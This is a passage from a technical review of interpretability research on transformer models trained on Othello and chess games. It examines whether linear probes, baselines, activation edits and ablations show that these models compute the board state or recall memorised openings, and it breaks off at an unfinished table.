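None of these experiments isolates the effect of repeated openings. Nobody seems to have trained a move-sequence model on human games with popular openings made less frequent, or on random games with repeated openings added. In the closest result, networks that take the board position as input did better on chess puzzles when every position appeared equally often in training.

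Thinning out the openings may have only a limited effect, because known lines make up only about a sixth of the plies in an average Lichess game. The network would also still learn plenty of human habits from later in the game.

Collections of random games can also have uneven openings. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) examined a public set of 990,623 random Othello games and found that one of Black's four equivalent first moves begins only 10.78% of them, instead of 25%. Play after the first move was random as intended, but cutting the file to 45 megabytes had removed many games that began with that move. A researcher comparing a model's accuracy on different squares could mistake this imbalance for something the model had learned. An experiment on repetition would have to check for such imbalances first.

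### Shortcuts in random-game models

Training on random games removes the benefit of knowing which moves people prefer, but a network can still use rules that are usually right. One example is the A4 rule described earlier, which comes from an Othello model trained only on random games.

In chess, training on random games seems to help with at least one rule. Balogh and Jelasity tested whether models predicted the end of the game at checkmate or stalemate and no earlier. The model trained on 10 million random games did so in 68.1% of cases, compared with 31.2% for the Lichess model. Resignations in the Lichess games can't be the only reason for the gap, because the model trained on 8 million engine games scored only 25.1%, and all of those games ended according to the rules.

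Yet the strongest opponent, which looks one ply ahead, succeeded against the same random-game model in 97.2% of games. The model made an illegal move in 44.5% of games and produced a false ending in 50.2%. The illegal moves that broke the rules for a particular piece mostly involved the king. Whether a king may move to a square depends on every enemy piece that could attack it, including pieces on the far side of the board. A model that has learned how each piece moves can still get this wrong. With no memorised human openings, the model's remaining errors are concentrated where the rules depend on the whole position.

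## Can a probe tell a computed board from a guessed one?

The tests described so far judge a model by its moves. A probe looks for the board in the model's activations instead. Even when the probe finds the correct board, the network may have computed it from the moves, recalled it as part of a known line, or guessed it from where pieces usually stand at that stage of a game.

### Training and scoring a probe

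To train a board probe, researchers run a finished model on many games and save its activations h after each ply. A chess or Othello program replays the same games and supplies the true content of every square. Only the probe learns, while the model stays fixed. A linear probe for square i computes

pᵢ = softmax(Wᵢh),

where Wᵢ has one row of weights for each possible content of the square. Each row turns the activations into a weighted sum, and the softmax function turns the sums into probabilities. An Othello square has three possible contents and a chess square thirteen. A nonlinear probe adds a layer of hidden units, so it can combine activations in ways that a weighted sum can't. The usual score is the share of squares, over all test positions, for which the probe's most probable answer is right.

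The simplicity of a linear probe is part of the evidence, because if a weighted sum is enough to read a complicated board, the network must already have done most of the computation. Nanda and colleagues warn that a sufficiently expressive probe may compute or memorise the answer itself instead of extracting it.

The choice of test data matters too. Li and colleagues randomly assigned individual pairs of activations and squares to training and testing, so neighbouring plies of one game could fall in both sets. Karvonen trained the probes on 10,000 games and tested them on another 10,000, none of which the model had seen. *From States to Dynamics* also splits the data by whole game, and its linear probe still reads 99.4% of squares correctly in the random-game Othello model. High scores in Othello therefore don't depend on having positions from the same game in both sets.

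Scores for single squares look better than scores for whole boards. A reader of *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* pointed out that its score of 99.2% is consistent with only about half of all positions being completely right, since an error rate of 0.8% is roughly one wrong square for every two boards. Karvonen's later figure of 99.6% means about one wrong square for every four boards, so at least 74% of boards must be perfect. Walker and Lyons's transformer scored 99.96% on human games, but that figure is for whole states. Karvonen's probes cover only the contents of squares, so they can't show whether a model tracks castling and en passant rights.

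### Scores in Othello and chess

Li and colleagues' best nonlinear probes had error rates of 9.4% on the championship-game model and 1.7% on the random-game model. Probes on an untrained copy of the network had an error rate of about 25%. Answering "empty" for every square would have been wrong 47% of the time.

The untrained network scores this well largely because occupied squares are easy to find. Li and colleagues note that a linear function of the input can separate them from empty ones. A probe that separated them perfectly but guessed each disc's colour at random would be wrong on half of the 47% of squares that hold discs, or 23.5% of all squares. That is close to the untrained network's error, so the trained models' advantage must come almost entirely from identifying colours better. If all their remaining errors concern colour, and discs fill 47% of squares in both sets of games,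 the probes misread about one disc in 28 for the random-game model and one in five for the championship model.

Li and colleagues' linear probes did much worse than their nonlinear ones, with errors above 20% for both models. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "theirs", the best linear score on the random-game model rose from 75.0% to 99.6%. A disc is black if it is "mine" and Black is to move, or if it is "theirs" and White is to move. No weighted sum can compute this either-or combination, but a few hidden units can, which probably explains why the nonlinear probes had succeeded with the original labels. A low probe score can therefore mean that the labels don't match how the network encodes the board.

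According to Karvonen, the same linear method gave poor results on the Othello model trained on human games. He suspected that the model was trained on too few games, and trained his chess models on 16 million. He used separate probes for White's and Black's moves, which removes the either-or problem. The probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly in the 16-layer model and 99.1% in the 8-layer model, against 74.7% and 75.0% for untrained networks of the same sizes. Learning from human games evidently doesn't prevent a model from representing the board well.

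Empty squares could raise a probe's chess score considerably, so Karvonen also gives an F1 score for each kind of piece. An F1 score is high only if the probe finds nearly all pieces of that kind and reports few that aren't there. The F1 scores range from 0.97 to nearly 1 for the trained models and from 0.47 to 0.68 for the untrained ones.

In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) examined a 12-layer chess model trained on 94 million Lichess games. Its top prediction was legal 99.9% of the time, but their linear probes peaked at 95% accuracy, or about three wrong squares per board. They sampled activations from the last five tokens of each game, which leaves out the opening of any game of normal length. That may explain part of the difference from Karvonen's scores, but they also sampled tokens in the middle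 of a move, and each probe had only one training position per game. They describe no separate test set for the probes, and the lack of one would tend to raise the score.

### How openings raise the score

A probe that always outputs the starting position scores 100% before the first move of a chess game. An ordinary ply changes two squares, the one a piece leaves and the one it reaches, so four plies change at most eight squares. The probe is then still right on at least 56 of the 64 squares, or 87.5%. It scores exactly that after e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6, because these four plies involve eight different squares.

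A better guess picks the commonest content of each square at each ply. Let qᵢₜ(c) be the share of games in which square i has content c after ply t. The expected accuracy of this baseline is

B(t) = (1/64) Σᵢ maxc qᵢₜ(c).

It uses the number of plies and nothing else about the game. If P(t) is the probe's accuracy at the same ply, its gain over the baseline is

G(t) = (P(t) − B(t)) / (1 − B(t)).

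A gain of 0 means that the probe does no better than the baseline, and a gain of 1 means that it makes no errors. With a probe at 99% and a baseline of 87.5%, the gain is 0.115 / 0.125 = 0.92, so the probe makes 92% fewer errors than the baseline. A probe at 95% has a gain of only 0.60 against the same baseline, but 0.86 against a baseline of 65% later in the game.

The baseline can rise again towards the end of a chess game, as captures empty the board. With ten pieces left, guessing "empty" for every square is right on 54 of 64, or 84%. Reporting the probe's gain over the baseline at each ply is therefore clearer than averaging it over the game.

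Nanda and colleagues calculated a baseline of this kind for random Othello games. It guesses the most common content of each square at each ply in 60,000 games and is right 61.8% of the time. A probe on the untrained network in Li and colleagues' experiment did better, at about 75%, because the network's activations still contain information about which squares are full. A fair comparison should use whichever baseline is higher. Nanda and colleagues also report 34–37% for an untrained network, but that isn't a useful baseline because a probe would score higher by always answering "empty".

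The table applies the gain formula to the best published scores. The studies use different baselines, and only one baseline bases its guess on ply alone, so the last column gives a rough idea of each result rather than a ranking.

| Model and probe | Accuracy | Baseline | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, championship games, nonlinear (Li and colleagues) | 90.6% | 74.6% (untrained network) | 0.63 |
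| Othello, random games, nonlinear (Li and colleagues) | 98.3% | 74.6% (untrained network) | 0.93 |
| Othello, random games, linear (Nanda and colleagues) | 99.6% | 61.8% (commonest content by ply) | 0.99 |
| Chess, human games, 8 layers (Karvonen) | 99.1% | 75.0% (untrained network) | 0.96 |
| Chess, human games, 16 layers (Karvonen) | 99.6% | 74.7% (untrained network) | 0.98 |
| Chess, human games, 12 layers (Davis and colleagues) | 95% | 78% (current token and its place) | 0.77 |

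Known lines probably contribute little to Karvonen's average. In Walker and Lyons's Lichess games, about 16% of plies followed a game in the training data. If Karvonen's probe made no errors on a similar share of positions, an overall score of 99.6% would still require about 99.5% on the rest. The model therefore represents the board well long after most games have diverged from those in the training data.

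Within a known line, however, even a gain of 1 doesn't show whether the network computed the board or recalled it, because a network could store the right board together with the line. A linear probe might not even need a stored board, because simple rules about which moves have occurred are enough in most openings. If g1f3 has occurred, there is a knight on f3, and if e2e4 has occurred, e2 is empty. After e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6, rules like these give all 64 squares correctly. They begin to fail when pieces move again or make captures.

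Li and colleagues' results suggest another way to avoid giving credit for squares that are easy to guess. They grouped squares by how long each had been in its current state. Probes of moderate size were less accurate on squares that had just changed or had last changed long ago than on those in between. Scoring only recently changed squares would show whether a network keeps giving the usual board after a game has departed from it.

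### Which controls exclude a guess?

The table lists six controls for testing other explanations of a high probe score, and shows how far the studies discussed here apply them to models trained on human games.

| Control | Explanation it tests | Use on human-game models |
|---|---|---|
| Same probe on an untrained network | A random mixture of the moves is enough | Li and colleagues in Othello, Karvonen in chess |
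| Control task with random labels | The probe memorises its training examples | Neither reports one |
| Probe that gets only the moves | A simple function of the moves is enough | Davis and colleagues, for one token at a time |
| Openings withheld from the probe | The probe recognises a line and supplies its board | Karvonen withholds games but not whole openings |
| Test on random games | The usual placement of pieces is enough | Balogh and Jelasity, indirectly |
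| Prefixes that differ in one early move | The ply number or recent moves are enough | Not reported in these studies |

The untrained network is a weak control for memorised openings. A probe would still do much better on a network that had learned only the usual boards of popular openings than on one with random weights. The comparison shows that training added information about the board, but not how the trained network obtains it.

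Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, address the possibility that the probe itself may be memorising. They assign each word a fixed random label and train a probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, the probe can succeed only by memorising which label goes with which word. A trustworthy probe does much better on the real task than on this control task.

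For chess, one could assign a random board to each of a few thousand opening lines and train the probe to predict it. If the probe learned the random boards as easily as the real ones, its success on the real boards could also come from memorising which board goes with each line. Linear probes are less prone to this than nonlinear ones, but a linear probe that reads 512 activations and chooses among thirteen possible contents still has 6,656 weights for each chess square.

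Comparison with a probe given only the moves would measure how much the network adds. The 78% baseline from Davis and colleagues comes from a probe on the model's input before the first layer, which contains only the current token and its position in the sequence. This is close to a baseline that uses only the ply number, except that it also includes the latest square played. A stricter baseline would give the probe all the moves so far. In a long game it would presumably score well above 78%, so the network's contribution would look smaller.

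The same comparison is easier in Othello, where Nanda and colleagues traced how the model trained on random games finds the empty squares. A probe separated full squares from empty ones with 76.8% accuracy before the first attention layer and 98.9% immediately after it. The network needed hardly any computation beyond that layer to tell which squares were empty.

Karvonen's test games were new to both the model and the probe, but many of them must have begun with the same openings as the probe's training games. By Blasius and Tönjes's formula, the boundary between popular and rare lines in a collection of 10,000 games is at about ply 10. One could remove all games with the Spanish opening from the probe's training data and then test the probe on those games. If it succeeded, it could read positions from the Spanish with a code it had learned from other openings. But the model would still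 have seen the Spanish many times, so it could have recalled the board and stored it in the same form as boards it computes.

A probe tested on random games can rely much less on where pieces usually stand. The test needs two probes, one trained on human games and one on random games. If only the probe trained on human games does badly on random games, it relied on human patterns, and the board can still be read from the model's activations. If both do badly, the model itself probably represents unusual boards less well. Karvonen applied his probe for playing strength to games with random openings, but reports no board-probe accuracy for them.

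Balogh and Jelasity provide indirect evidence from less typical games. They trained linear probes on the last layer of each model, using 50,000 games from that model's training set. Against an opponent that tries to maximise the probe's error, the Lichess model's illegal moves were legal on the probe's board in only 19.3% of cases. The share was 30.5% for the model trained on the much smaller Millionbase collection and 14.4% for the model trained on 10 million random games. In the remaining cases, the probe's board was accurate enough to rule the move out.

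These results suggest that a probe can still read a board from the model in games where the model makes an illegal move. Whether the model uses that board is a separate question. The results also don't show how accurate the board is, because a board with several wrong squares may still rule out a particular illegal move.

The earlier pair e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 and g2g3 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 shows why the choice of squares matters as much as the choice of games. Suppose a network represented the first board for both games. In the second game, a probe would still be right on 60 of 64 squares (94%), missing only e2, e4, g2 and g3, the only squares where the boards differ. Its score on those four squares alone would be 100% for the first game and 0% for the second.

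More generally, any method that gives the same board for both prefixes can't exceed 50% on the squares that differ. A higher score therefore rules out guessing from the ply number or the last few moves. A network that records which moves have occurred but not their order could still pass, so the test also needs games like the earlier ones with captures on d5.

### Do different move orders produce similar activations?

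Davis and colleagues tested whether different move sequences that reach the same board produce similar activations. They selected boards that at least ten of 200,000 sequences had reached. They compared the activations using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and about 0 when their directions are unrelated.

On average, activations for the same board were more similar to each other than activations in general, by 0.04 at the input, 0.24 after the first layer and 0.70 after the twelfth. Davis and colleagues conclude that the model's representation depends on the position rather than on the moves that led to it.

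The growth across layers fits that conclusion but doesn't establish it, because activations that recorded only the opening and the ply number would also be more alike within these groups than across the population. A board that ten of 200,000 sequences reach is almost certainly a common one and probably comes early in the game, so the sequences that lead to it are likely to have the same length and many of the same moves. The general population contains positions from all kinds of games and stages.

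A stronger comparison would match each same-board pair with another pair of sequences that have the same length, the same last move and almost the same earlier moves, but lead to different boards. If the activations were still more alike for the same-board pairs, they would have to reflect the board itself. Using rare move orders would also help, since the network could have learned separately that several popular orders have similar continuations. The experiment compares activations rather than predicted moves, so it doesn't replace the transposition test described earlier.

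### At which layer does the board appear?

The layer at which a board first becomes readable may also help distinguish recall from computation. For each position in random Othello games, Nanda and colleagues looked for the earliest layer at which the probes identified all 64 squares correctly. They also applied the model's final output step to each layer and looked for the earliest layer where this gave exactly the legal moves.

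In the first few plies, the board and the legal moves sometimes both appeared at the first layer. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised these positions, since there are few possible openings. But a board with only a few discs also takes little computation to work out, so appearing at the first layer fits either explanation.

From about ply 30, the correct legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the correct board, and this became more common towards the end of the game. It still happened when Nanda and colleagues required only 90% of the squares to be correct, or only the squares that make the legal moves legal. They suggest that simpler circuits may be enough late in the game, when a move to any remaining empty square is more likely to be legal. For example, the model could check whether an empty square has enemy discs around it without working out every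 line. That would be a shortcut, even though the model was not trained on human games. The probes' accuracy also fell late in the game, perhaps because the model no longer needed a perfect board as much or because the board had become too hard to compute.

For a chess model trained on human games, one could compare positions from known and new lines at the same ply, with similar numbers of moved pieces. If a probe could read the boards from known lines several layers earlier, recall would be a likely reason. Karvonen reports accuracy by layer only as an average over positions. It peaks at layer 6 in the 8-layer model and at layer 12 in the 16-layer model, so on average both models use most of their layers to produce their most accurate board.

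### One changed move in Othello-GPT

*From States to Dynamics* uses a control similar to the paired-prefix one on the random-game Othello model, but changes the last move instead of an early one. Each pair consists of a move between plies 10 and 34 that flips exactly one disc, and another legal move from the same position that leaves that disc unchanged and can't affect it along any line.

The two prefixes differ only in the last move, so a guess based on the ply number or the earlier moves would give the disc the same colour in both. Over 1,000 pairs, however, the probe's log-odds of "mine" against "theirs" differed by an average of 14, a factor of about a million in the odds. The represented colour therefore depends on the last move. The probe's training data included most of the games these pairs came from, which weakens the result as a test on new games, but the alternative moves were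 not the ones played in those games.

This excludes a board guessed from the earlier moves alone. It doesn't exclude local rules like the one for A4, which also depend on the last move. To detect errors from such rules, the pairs would have to include positions where a rule that usually works predicts the wrong colour.

The study then tests whether the activations also show when a move breaks the rules. It distinguishes moves to an occupied square, moves to an empty square that capture nothing, and moves that would be legal only for the opponent. For each test position, it changes only the latest move, replacing the legal move played in the game with an illegal one. A linear probe uses the activations after that move to classify it as legal or illegal.

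On held-out games, the probe was right 89.0% of the time, where chance is 50%. When it had to name the kind of violation, it was right 77.6% of the time, where chance is 25%. It did worst on moves to occupied squares, although occupied squares are the easiest part of the board to read. This may be because such a move leaves the set of occupied squares unchanged, so the activations after it contain little sign of a problem.

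The 50% baseline is generous to the probe. A corner move is usually illegal early in the game, and the squares next to the centre fill up sooner than the edges, so a guess based only on the square and the ply number would exceed 50%. The probe's gain over that guess would better measure how much it reads from the position.

The study also tries to detect violations without labelled examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the activations move from one ply to the next and compares that distance with the norm for that ply in legal games. Illegal moves tend to produce shorter steps. Given one illegal and one legal move, the method rates the illegal one more suspicious about 68% of the time, or 75% when it uses features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses the activations as a small number of active features. The scores for legal and illegal moves overlap heavily. At the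 threshold chosen for the original activations, the detector flagged 37% of the legal moves in a matched test.

In the same study, Othello-GPT generated 1,000 games by sampling from its own probabilities, and 885 of them contained only legal moves. An illegal move in 11.5% of games corresponds to an error rate of about 0.2% per ply, roughly twenty times the rate for the model's top predictions. A higher rate is expected, because sampling sometimes selects a low-probability move.

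In a model trained on random games, an illegal move is also an unexpected one, since every legal move has a substantial probability. The legality probe and the step-length detector may therefore respond to how unexpected a move is as well as to whether it is illegal. In human games, many legal moves are also unexpected, so a test on Chess-GPT could pair illegal moves with legal ones that people almost never play and that have the same low probability under the model. If a probe could still separate them on openings absent from its training data, the activations would have to contain information about the rules beyond what people usually play.

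## Do interventions and ablations show what the model uses?

A probe can find an accurate board in a model's activations even if the model never uses it to choose moves. Researchers test whether the model uses the board by editing it and checking whether the predicted moves change to match the edited version.

### How to edit one square

Li and colleagues did this with Othello-GPT. Suppose a white disc is on E6 and they want the model to treat it as black. Let B′ be the same board with only that disc changed to black. The edit works as follows.

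1. Run the model on the prefix up to layer 4 and take the activations x at the last ply.
2. Measure the error L between the board that the probe reads from x and the target board B′.
3. Move the activations a small step in the direction that reduces this error fastest, and repeat until the probe reads a black disc on E6:

   x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x, where α is the size of the step.

4. Put x′ back into the model, run the next layer, and make the same edit again, up to the last layer.
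5. Compare the model's predictions with the legal moves on B′.

A single edit is usually not enough, because later layers also use activations from earlier plies, which still encode the old board. In one example, Li and colleagues flipped a disc on C4 at layer 5, and layer 6 flipped it back. When they repeated the edit in later layers, the disc stayed flipped.

The error count for an edit is the number of illegal moves among the model's N highest-ranked moves, plus the number of legal moves missing from them, where N is the number of legal moves on B′. Since the model gets exactly N moves, each illegal move takes the place of a legal one and counts as two errors. An average of 0.12 errors therefore means that at least 94% of the edits produced exactly the right set of moves.

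Nanda and colleagues found a simpler edit that works equally well. They add the linear probe's direction for "mine", "theirs" or "empty" to the activations at each layer, without repeated steps. Karvonen used a similar method to delete pieces in Chess-GPT. The table compares the model's predictions before and after the edit with the edited board.

| Model and training games | Edit | Before | After |
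|---|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT, random games (Li and colleagues) | Flip a disc, reachable board | 2.68 errors | 0.12 errors |
| Same model | Flip a disc, unreachable board | 2.59 errors | 0.06 errors |
| Same model (Nanda and colleagues) | Flip a disc | 2.72 errors | 0.10 errors |
| Same model | Erase a disc | 2.73 errors | 0.02 errors |
| Chess-GPT, 8 layers, human games (Karvonen) | Delete a piece | 41.0% legal | 90.4% legal |
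| Chess-GPT, 16 layers, human games | Delete a piece | 40.5% legal | 92.0% legal |

No legal game leads to the boards in the second row, so the model can't have memorised what to play on them. Later layers must be working out moves from the edited squares. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports similar results for a small Othello model with four layers and one attention head per layer.

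These Othello results come from a model trained on random games, which had no popular openings to recall. For the model trained on championship games, Li and colleagues used edits only to map which squares matter for a prediction. They edited each square in turn and recorded how far the probability of the model's top move fell. The squares that made the move legal stood out clearly in the random-game model. They usually mattered in the championship model too, but so did many others.

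Li and colleagues attribute the difference to strategy, since strong moves depend on the whole board. It may also arise because the probes misclassify far more discs in the championship model, which makes the edits less precise. The maps suggest that the board affects the championship model's choices, but they don't show whether its moves would be legal on an edited board.

### Deleting a chess piece

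Karvonen's experiment is the best evidence that a model trained on human games uses its internal representation of the board. For each of 5,000 positions, he found a piece that the model was about to move, such as a white pawn on c2 moving to c3. He subtracted the probe's direction for that piece and square ("my pawn on c2" in this example) from the activations in several layers, and removed the piece from the real board too. He then sampled five moves from the model and checked whether they were legal without the piece.

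The rate before the edit is low, about 41%, because of how he chose the pieces. The unedited model often moves the piece that is no longer there. The edit could therefore raise the score just by discouraging moves with that piece, even if the model never treated its square as empty.

The legal-move rates on the original board help to rule out the possibility that the model only avoids the deleted piece. After the edit, 92.0% of the 16-layer model's moves were legal on the board without the piece, but only 85.4% were legal on the original board. At least 6.6% of its moves must therefore have been legal only because the piece was gone, such as a queen moving to the empty square. For the 8-layer model, this share is at least 8.6%. Without the edit, just 0.1% of the 16-layer model's moves were illegal on the original board.

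The edit still fails about one time in twelve, partly because a single strength doesn't suit every position. When Karvonen tried a range of strengths for each move, at least one produced a legal move about 98% of the time. That is an upper limit, because he chose each strength after seeing which ones worked.

Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar report a similar success rate, 88%, for linear-probe edits on their Lichess model, but only 41% for edits using sparse autoencoder features. An edit can therefore fail because the researchers chose the wrong directions, even when the model does use the board state.

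Neither experiment compares lines seen in training with new ones. In Walker and Lyons's Lichess games, about 84% of plies came after the game had diverged from the training record, so an edit could work well on average even if the model mostly recalled moves in the opening.

### Evidence that predictions ignore the probe's board

Balogh and Jelasity, by contrast, find that in their 24 chess models the board read by the probe has little causal connection with the predicted move. The choice of games can't explain the difference, because their Lichess model and Chess-GPT were trained on the same collection of 16 million games.

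Part of their evidence comes from gradients. A gradient shows which small change in the activations would increase an error fastest. They calculated one gradient for the probe's error in reading the board, g_B, and another for the model's error in predicting the next token, g_N. They then measured the cosine distance between them:

distance = 1 − (g_B · g_N) / (|g_B| |g_N|).

The distance is 0 if the gradients point the same way and 1 if they are perpendicular. The average over 10,000 games ranged from 0.966 to 1.000 across the models. Even the smallest value, from the Lichess model trained on the next token, corresponds to an angle of about 88 degrees. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the two tasks use independent parts of the activations.

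Training on human moves may help explain a large angle, because in a position with 30 legal moves, a slightly clearer board does little to show which one the player chose. But it can't be the whole explanation, since the distances were also 0.982 to 0.989 for models trained to predict every legal move, for which a clearer board should help more.

One opponent tried to make the probe's board as wrong as possible. If the model picked its moves from that board, these errors should soon lead it to play illegal moves. The opponent increased the probe's errors, but it beat the Lichess model less often than random play did.

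Only 19.3% of the illegal moves that this opponent forced from the Lichess model were legal on the probe's board, which correctly ruled out the other 80.7%. One sentence in the paper describes the table's figures as the share of moves that were also illegal on the probe's board, but the table's caption says "legal", and a second Lichess model supports the caption. Its probe was almost perfect, so nearly all its illegal moves must also have been illegal on the probe's board. That model's figure of 2.3% therefore makes sense only as the share that were legal.

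A model can misapply a rule to a correct board, for instance by moving a pinned piece, so the 80.7% doesn't prove that the model ignored its board. Separating misapplied rules from moves of pieces that aren't there would make the figure easier to interpret.

### Was the attack really weak?

Success rates per game are again misleading because the games differed in length. When the models trained on random games faced the opponent that misled the probe, games lasted 35 to 46 plies after the opening, compared with 79 to 107 against the random opponent. The table therefore gives estimated illegal moves per 1,000, calculated as before.

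| Training games | Random opponent | Least likely move | Largest probe error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 15 | 22 | 30 |
| 2 million random | 6.4 | 14 | 22 |
| 10 million random | 1.7 | 5.3 | 6.1 |

By this measure, misleading the probe was two to three and a half times as effective as playing at random. Much of that advantage seems to come from playing strange moves, since the opponent that always chose the least likely move did nearly as well. But the remaining difference is what we would expect if the board had some influence on the predictions. The estimate covers only models trained on random games, and the Lichess model may behave differently.

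Balogh and Jelasity also trained models to output the board and the next token together. For the Lichess games, this raised the last-layer probe's accuracy from 97.0% to almost 100%, but the legal-move rate on unseen games hardly changed (99.85% and 99.83%). They take this as more evidence that the board and the predictions are separate.

But the model with the extra board training did better after unusual openings. After 60 random plies, the random opponent beat it in 34.3% of games, compared with 49.5% for the ordinary model. Learning the board may have improved its predictions where human habits were least useful. The difference could also come from chance variation between training runs, since there is only one model of each kind.

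### Does the last layer explain the conflict?

Balogh and Jelasity's probes read only the last layer. That layer's activations x are used only in a single linear step, z = Ux, which gives each token a score using a fixed weight matrix U. Any information about the board in x that this step doesn't pick up has no further effect on the prediction, even if earlier layers used it heavily.

This also limits the gradients. Their models have 71 tokens: 64 squares, four promotion pieces and three markers for the start, the end and padding. The next-token gradient at the last layer can therefore vary in at most 71 of the 768 dimensions. Information about the board can occupy any of the others without affecting the output, so nearly perpendicular gradients are easy to get.

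Karvonen's single-layer tests support the same conclusion. He edited one layer at a time in the 8-layer Chess-GPT and measured how often the model's moves were legal on the board with a piece removed. With no edit, the rate was 41.0%.

| Layer edited | Legal moves | Change from no edit (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | −33.3 |
| 2 | 23.0% | −18.0 |
| 3 | 47.6% | +6.6 |
| 4 | 73.4% | +32.4 |
| 5 | 85.5% | +44.5 |
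| 6 | 77.2% | +36.2 |
| 7 | 56.8% | +15.8 |
| 8 | 42.5% | +1.5 |

Editing layer 5 alone works almost as well as editing several layers, but editing layer 8 alone does almost nothing. Li and colleagues found the same in Othello. When they edited only the deepest layers, the probe decoded the new board, but the model had too little computation left to adapt its predictions.

Chess-GPT evidently uses its board representation in the middle layers, and a study of only the last layer would have found little sign of this. The choice of layer therefore probably explains much of the conflict, especially the gradient result. It may also explain why the attack was weak, since errors in the last layer's board representation may differ from those in the representation that earlier layers used.

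However, nobody appears to have applied both methods to the same chess model. Balogh and Jelasity's models have 12 layers and read UCI notation, whereas Chess-GPT reads chess-book notation one character at a time. Repeating Balogh and Jelasity's measurements at layers 5 to 9 would be a direct check. *From States to Dynamics* reads Othello-GPT after layer 5 because the board can be decoded very accurately there.

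Angles between directions can also be a poor guide to what an edit will do. *MetaOthello* (2026) trained transformers on mixtures of Othello variants with different rules. For one pair of variants, the probes' directions were only moderately similar, yet directions learned from one variant edited the model's representation of the other's board about as well as directions learned from that other variant.

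### What to put in place of the board

An edit replaces the true board with a different one. An ablation tries to take away the information altogether, but something still has to go in its place. Let the columns of U now be perpendicular directions of length 1 that cover the part of the activations to remove. Then the common methods all have the form

h′ = h − UUᵀ(h − r),

which replaces that part of h with the same part of r. In zero ablation, r is 0. In mean ablation, it is the average over many games. In resampled ablation, it is the activation from another game chosen at random.

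The choice matters a lot in human openings. Suppose one direction has the value +2 when e2 is empty and −2 when a pawn stands there, and that e2 is empty after four plies in nine games out of ten. The average value at that point is then +1.6.

| Method | New value | Effect when e2 is empty (+2) | Effect when e2 holds a pawn (−2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | The information is lost | The information is lost |
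| Mean | +1.6 | Almost no change | e2 looks empty |
| Resampled | +2 nine times in ten | Usually no change | e2 usually looks empty |

In a common opening such as e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6, mean and resampled ablation would replace the model's representation of the board with the usual one, which is nearly the same. The model would still predict f1b5, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that it doesn't use the board.

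Zero ablation avoids this in the example because 0 lies halfway between the two values. But if values along a direction normally range from 8 to 12, later layers never received a 0 in training, and predictions may get much worse for that reason alone. Resampling keeps each value realistic, and a researcher can make it more informative by drawing equally from games where e2 is empty and games where it is occupied. Even then, the model gets a wrong board half the time rather than no board, so its error rate doesn't measure how well it does without one.

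### Backup components and collateral damage

An ablation may have no effect because another part of the network takes over. Nanda and colleagues had to edit several layers before Othello-GPT changed its predictions. They suggest that information from earlier layers may survive a small edit, or that the model may repair its own computation after an intervention, as in the "Hydra effect" described in language models. Layer 6 restoring the disc on C4 looks like such a repair, but it doesn't show which explanation is right.

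In a model trained on human games, recall could act as a backup. Suppose the model normally uses its internal board representation to predict moves in the Spanish opening, but has also memorised the usual replies. Removing the representation would then leave its predictions intact. This would show that the model can predict those moves without the representation, but not that it normally does.

An intervention can also remove or change too much. When Karvonen deleted the pawn on c2, the probe also became less certain about the other pawns. A reader of *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* suggested that the model may represent familiar groups of pieces as well as single squares, so deleting one piece would disturb the whole group. Such a disturbance could make a model play illegal moves even if it never used the square that was changed.

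Karvonen's edit at layer 1 lowered the legal-move rate from 41.0% to 7.7%, so it must have disrupted much more than the model's representation of one piece. *MetaOthello* likewise warns that adding a direction at every layer gives the strongest control but may change too much.

A useful control is to make an equally large change in a random direction, or to edit a square unrelated to the move. If the model's rate of legal moves falls just as much, the original result was probably due to general damage. It also helps to check that moves elsewhere on the board keep their usual probabilities.

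The right strength for an edit may depend on the ply. *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models (Student Abstract)* (Davis and Sukthankar, 2025) found that the strength of an edit to a chess model should fall exponentially as the input gets longer. An edit of fixed strength could be too weak early in a game or too strong later. Researchers comparing openings with middlegames could then mistake the effect of using the wrong strength for a change in how the model works.

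### Four tests

A tester could apply these methods to memorised openings by comparing e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 with g2g3 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6. White's bishop can then go to b5 only in the first game and to g2 only in the second. To move away from known lines, the tester could replace the last three plies of both games with a7a5 h2h3 h7h6. These are legal after either first move, and the same two bishop moves still distinguish the boards. The tester would first have to check that the new prefixes are missing from the training games.

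An ablation can't remove the board-state directions for the whole chessboard. Each square has 13 possible contents, which give up to 12 independent directions, so 64 squares could need 768. Chess-GPT's activations have only 512 dimensions, so removing every board direction might leave nothing. Othello needs only 128 directions, two for each of its 64 squares. In chess, a tester could instead remove the 24 directions for e2 and g2, and compare the effect with removing the directions for two squares that don't affect the bishop.

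One test blocks all later tokens from attending to the first ply, in every layer. Blocking only the last token isn't enough, because the tokens in between may already have copied the information. A lookup that needs the whole prefix can no longer find its match. A model that tracks the board should lose only what depended on the hidden ply. If that ply is e2e4, the legality of a later f1b5 becomes uncertain, but that of b1c3 doesn't. However, e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 usually follows e2e4, so a model trained on human games might infer the hidden move from those three. A rarer continuation is less likely to reveal it.

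To swap activations between the two prefixes at the last ply, the tester should copy only the directions for e2, e4, g2 and g3, the four squares where the boards differ. This uses the formula for ablation, with r taken from the other game. Copying all the activations would prove little, because they contain any recalled reply as well as the board. The prediction would follow them whichever of the two the model used.

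To edit the board in the middle of a known line, the tester moves the white pawn from e4 back to e2 in the activations after the four plies with e2e4. This blocks the bishop without deleting it. For Othello, *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) sensibly uses only edits that leave no disconnected groups of discs and change the legal moves.

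The table shows what should happen to a model that uses only lookup and to one that uses only state tracking. "Known line" means the prefix with e2e4.

| Test | Lookup, known line | Lookup, off known lines | State tracking, on or off known lines |
|---|---|---|---|
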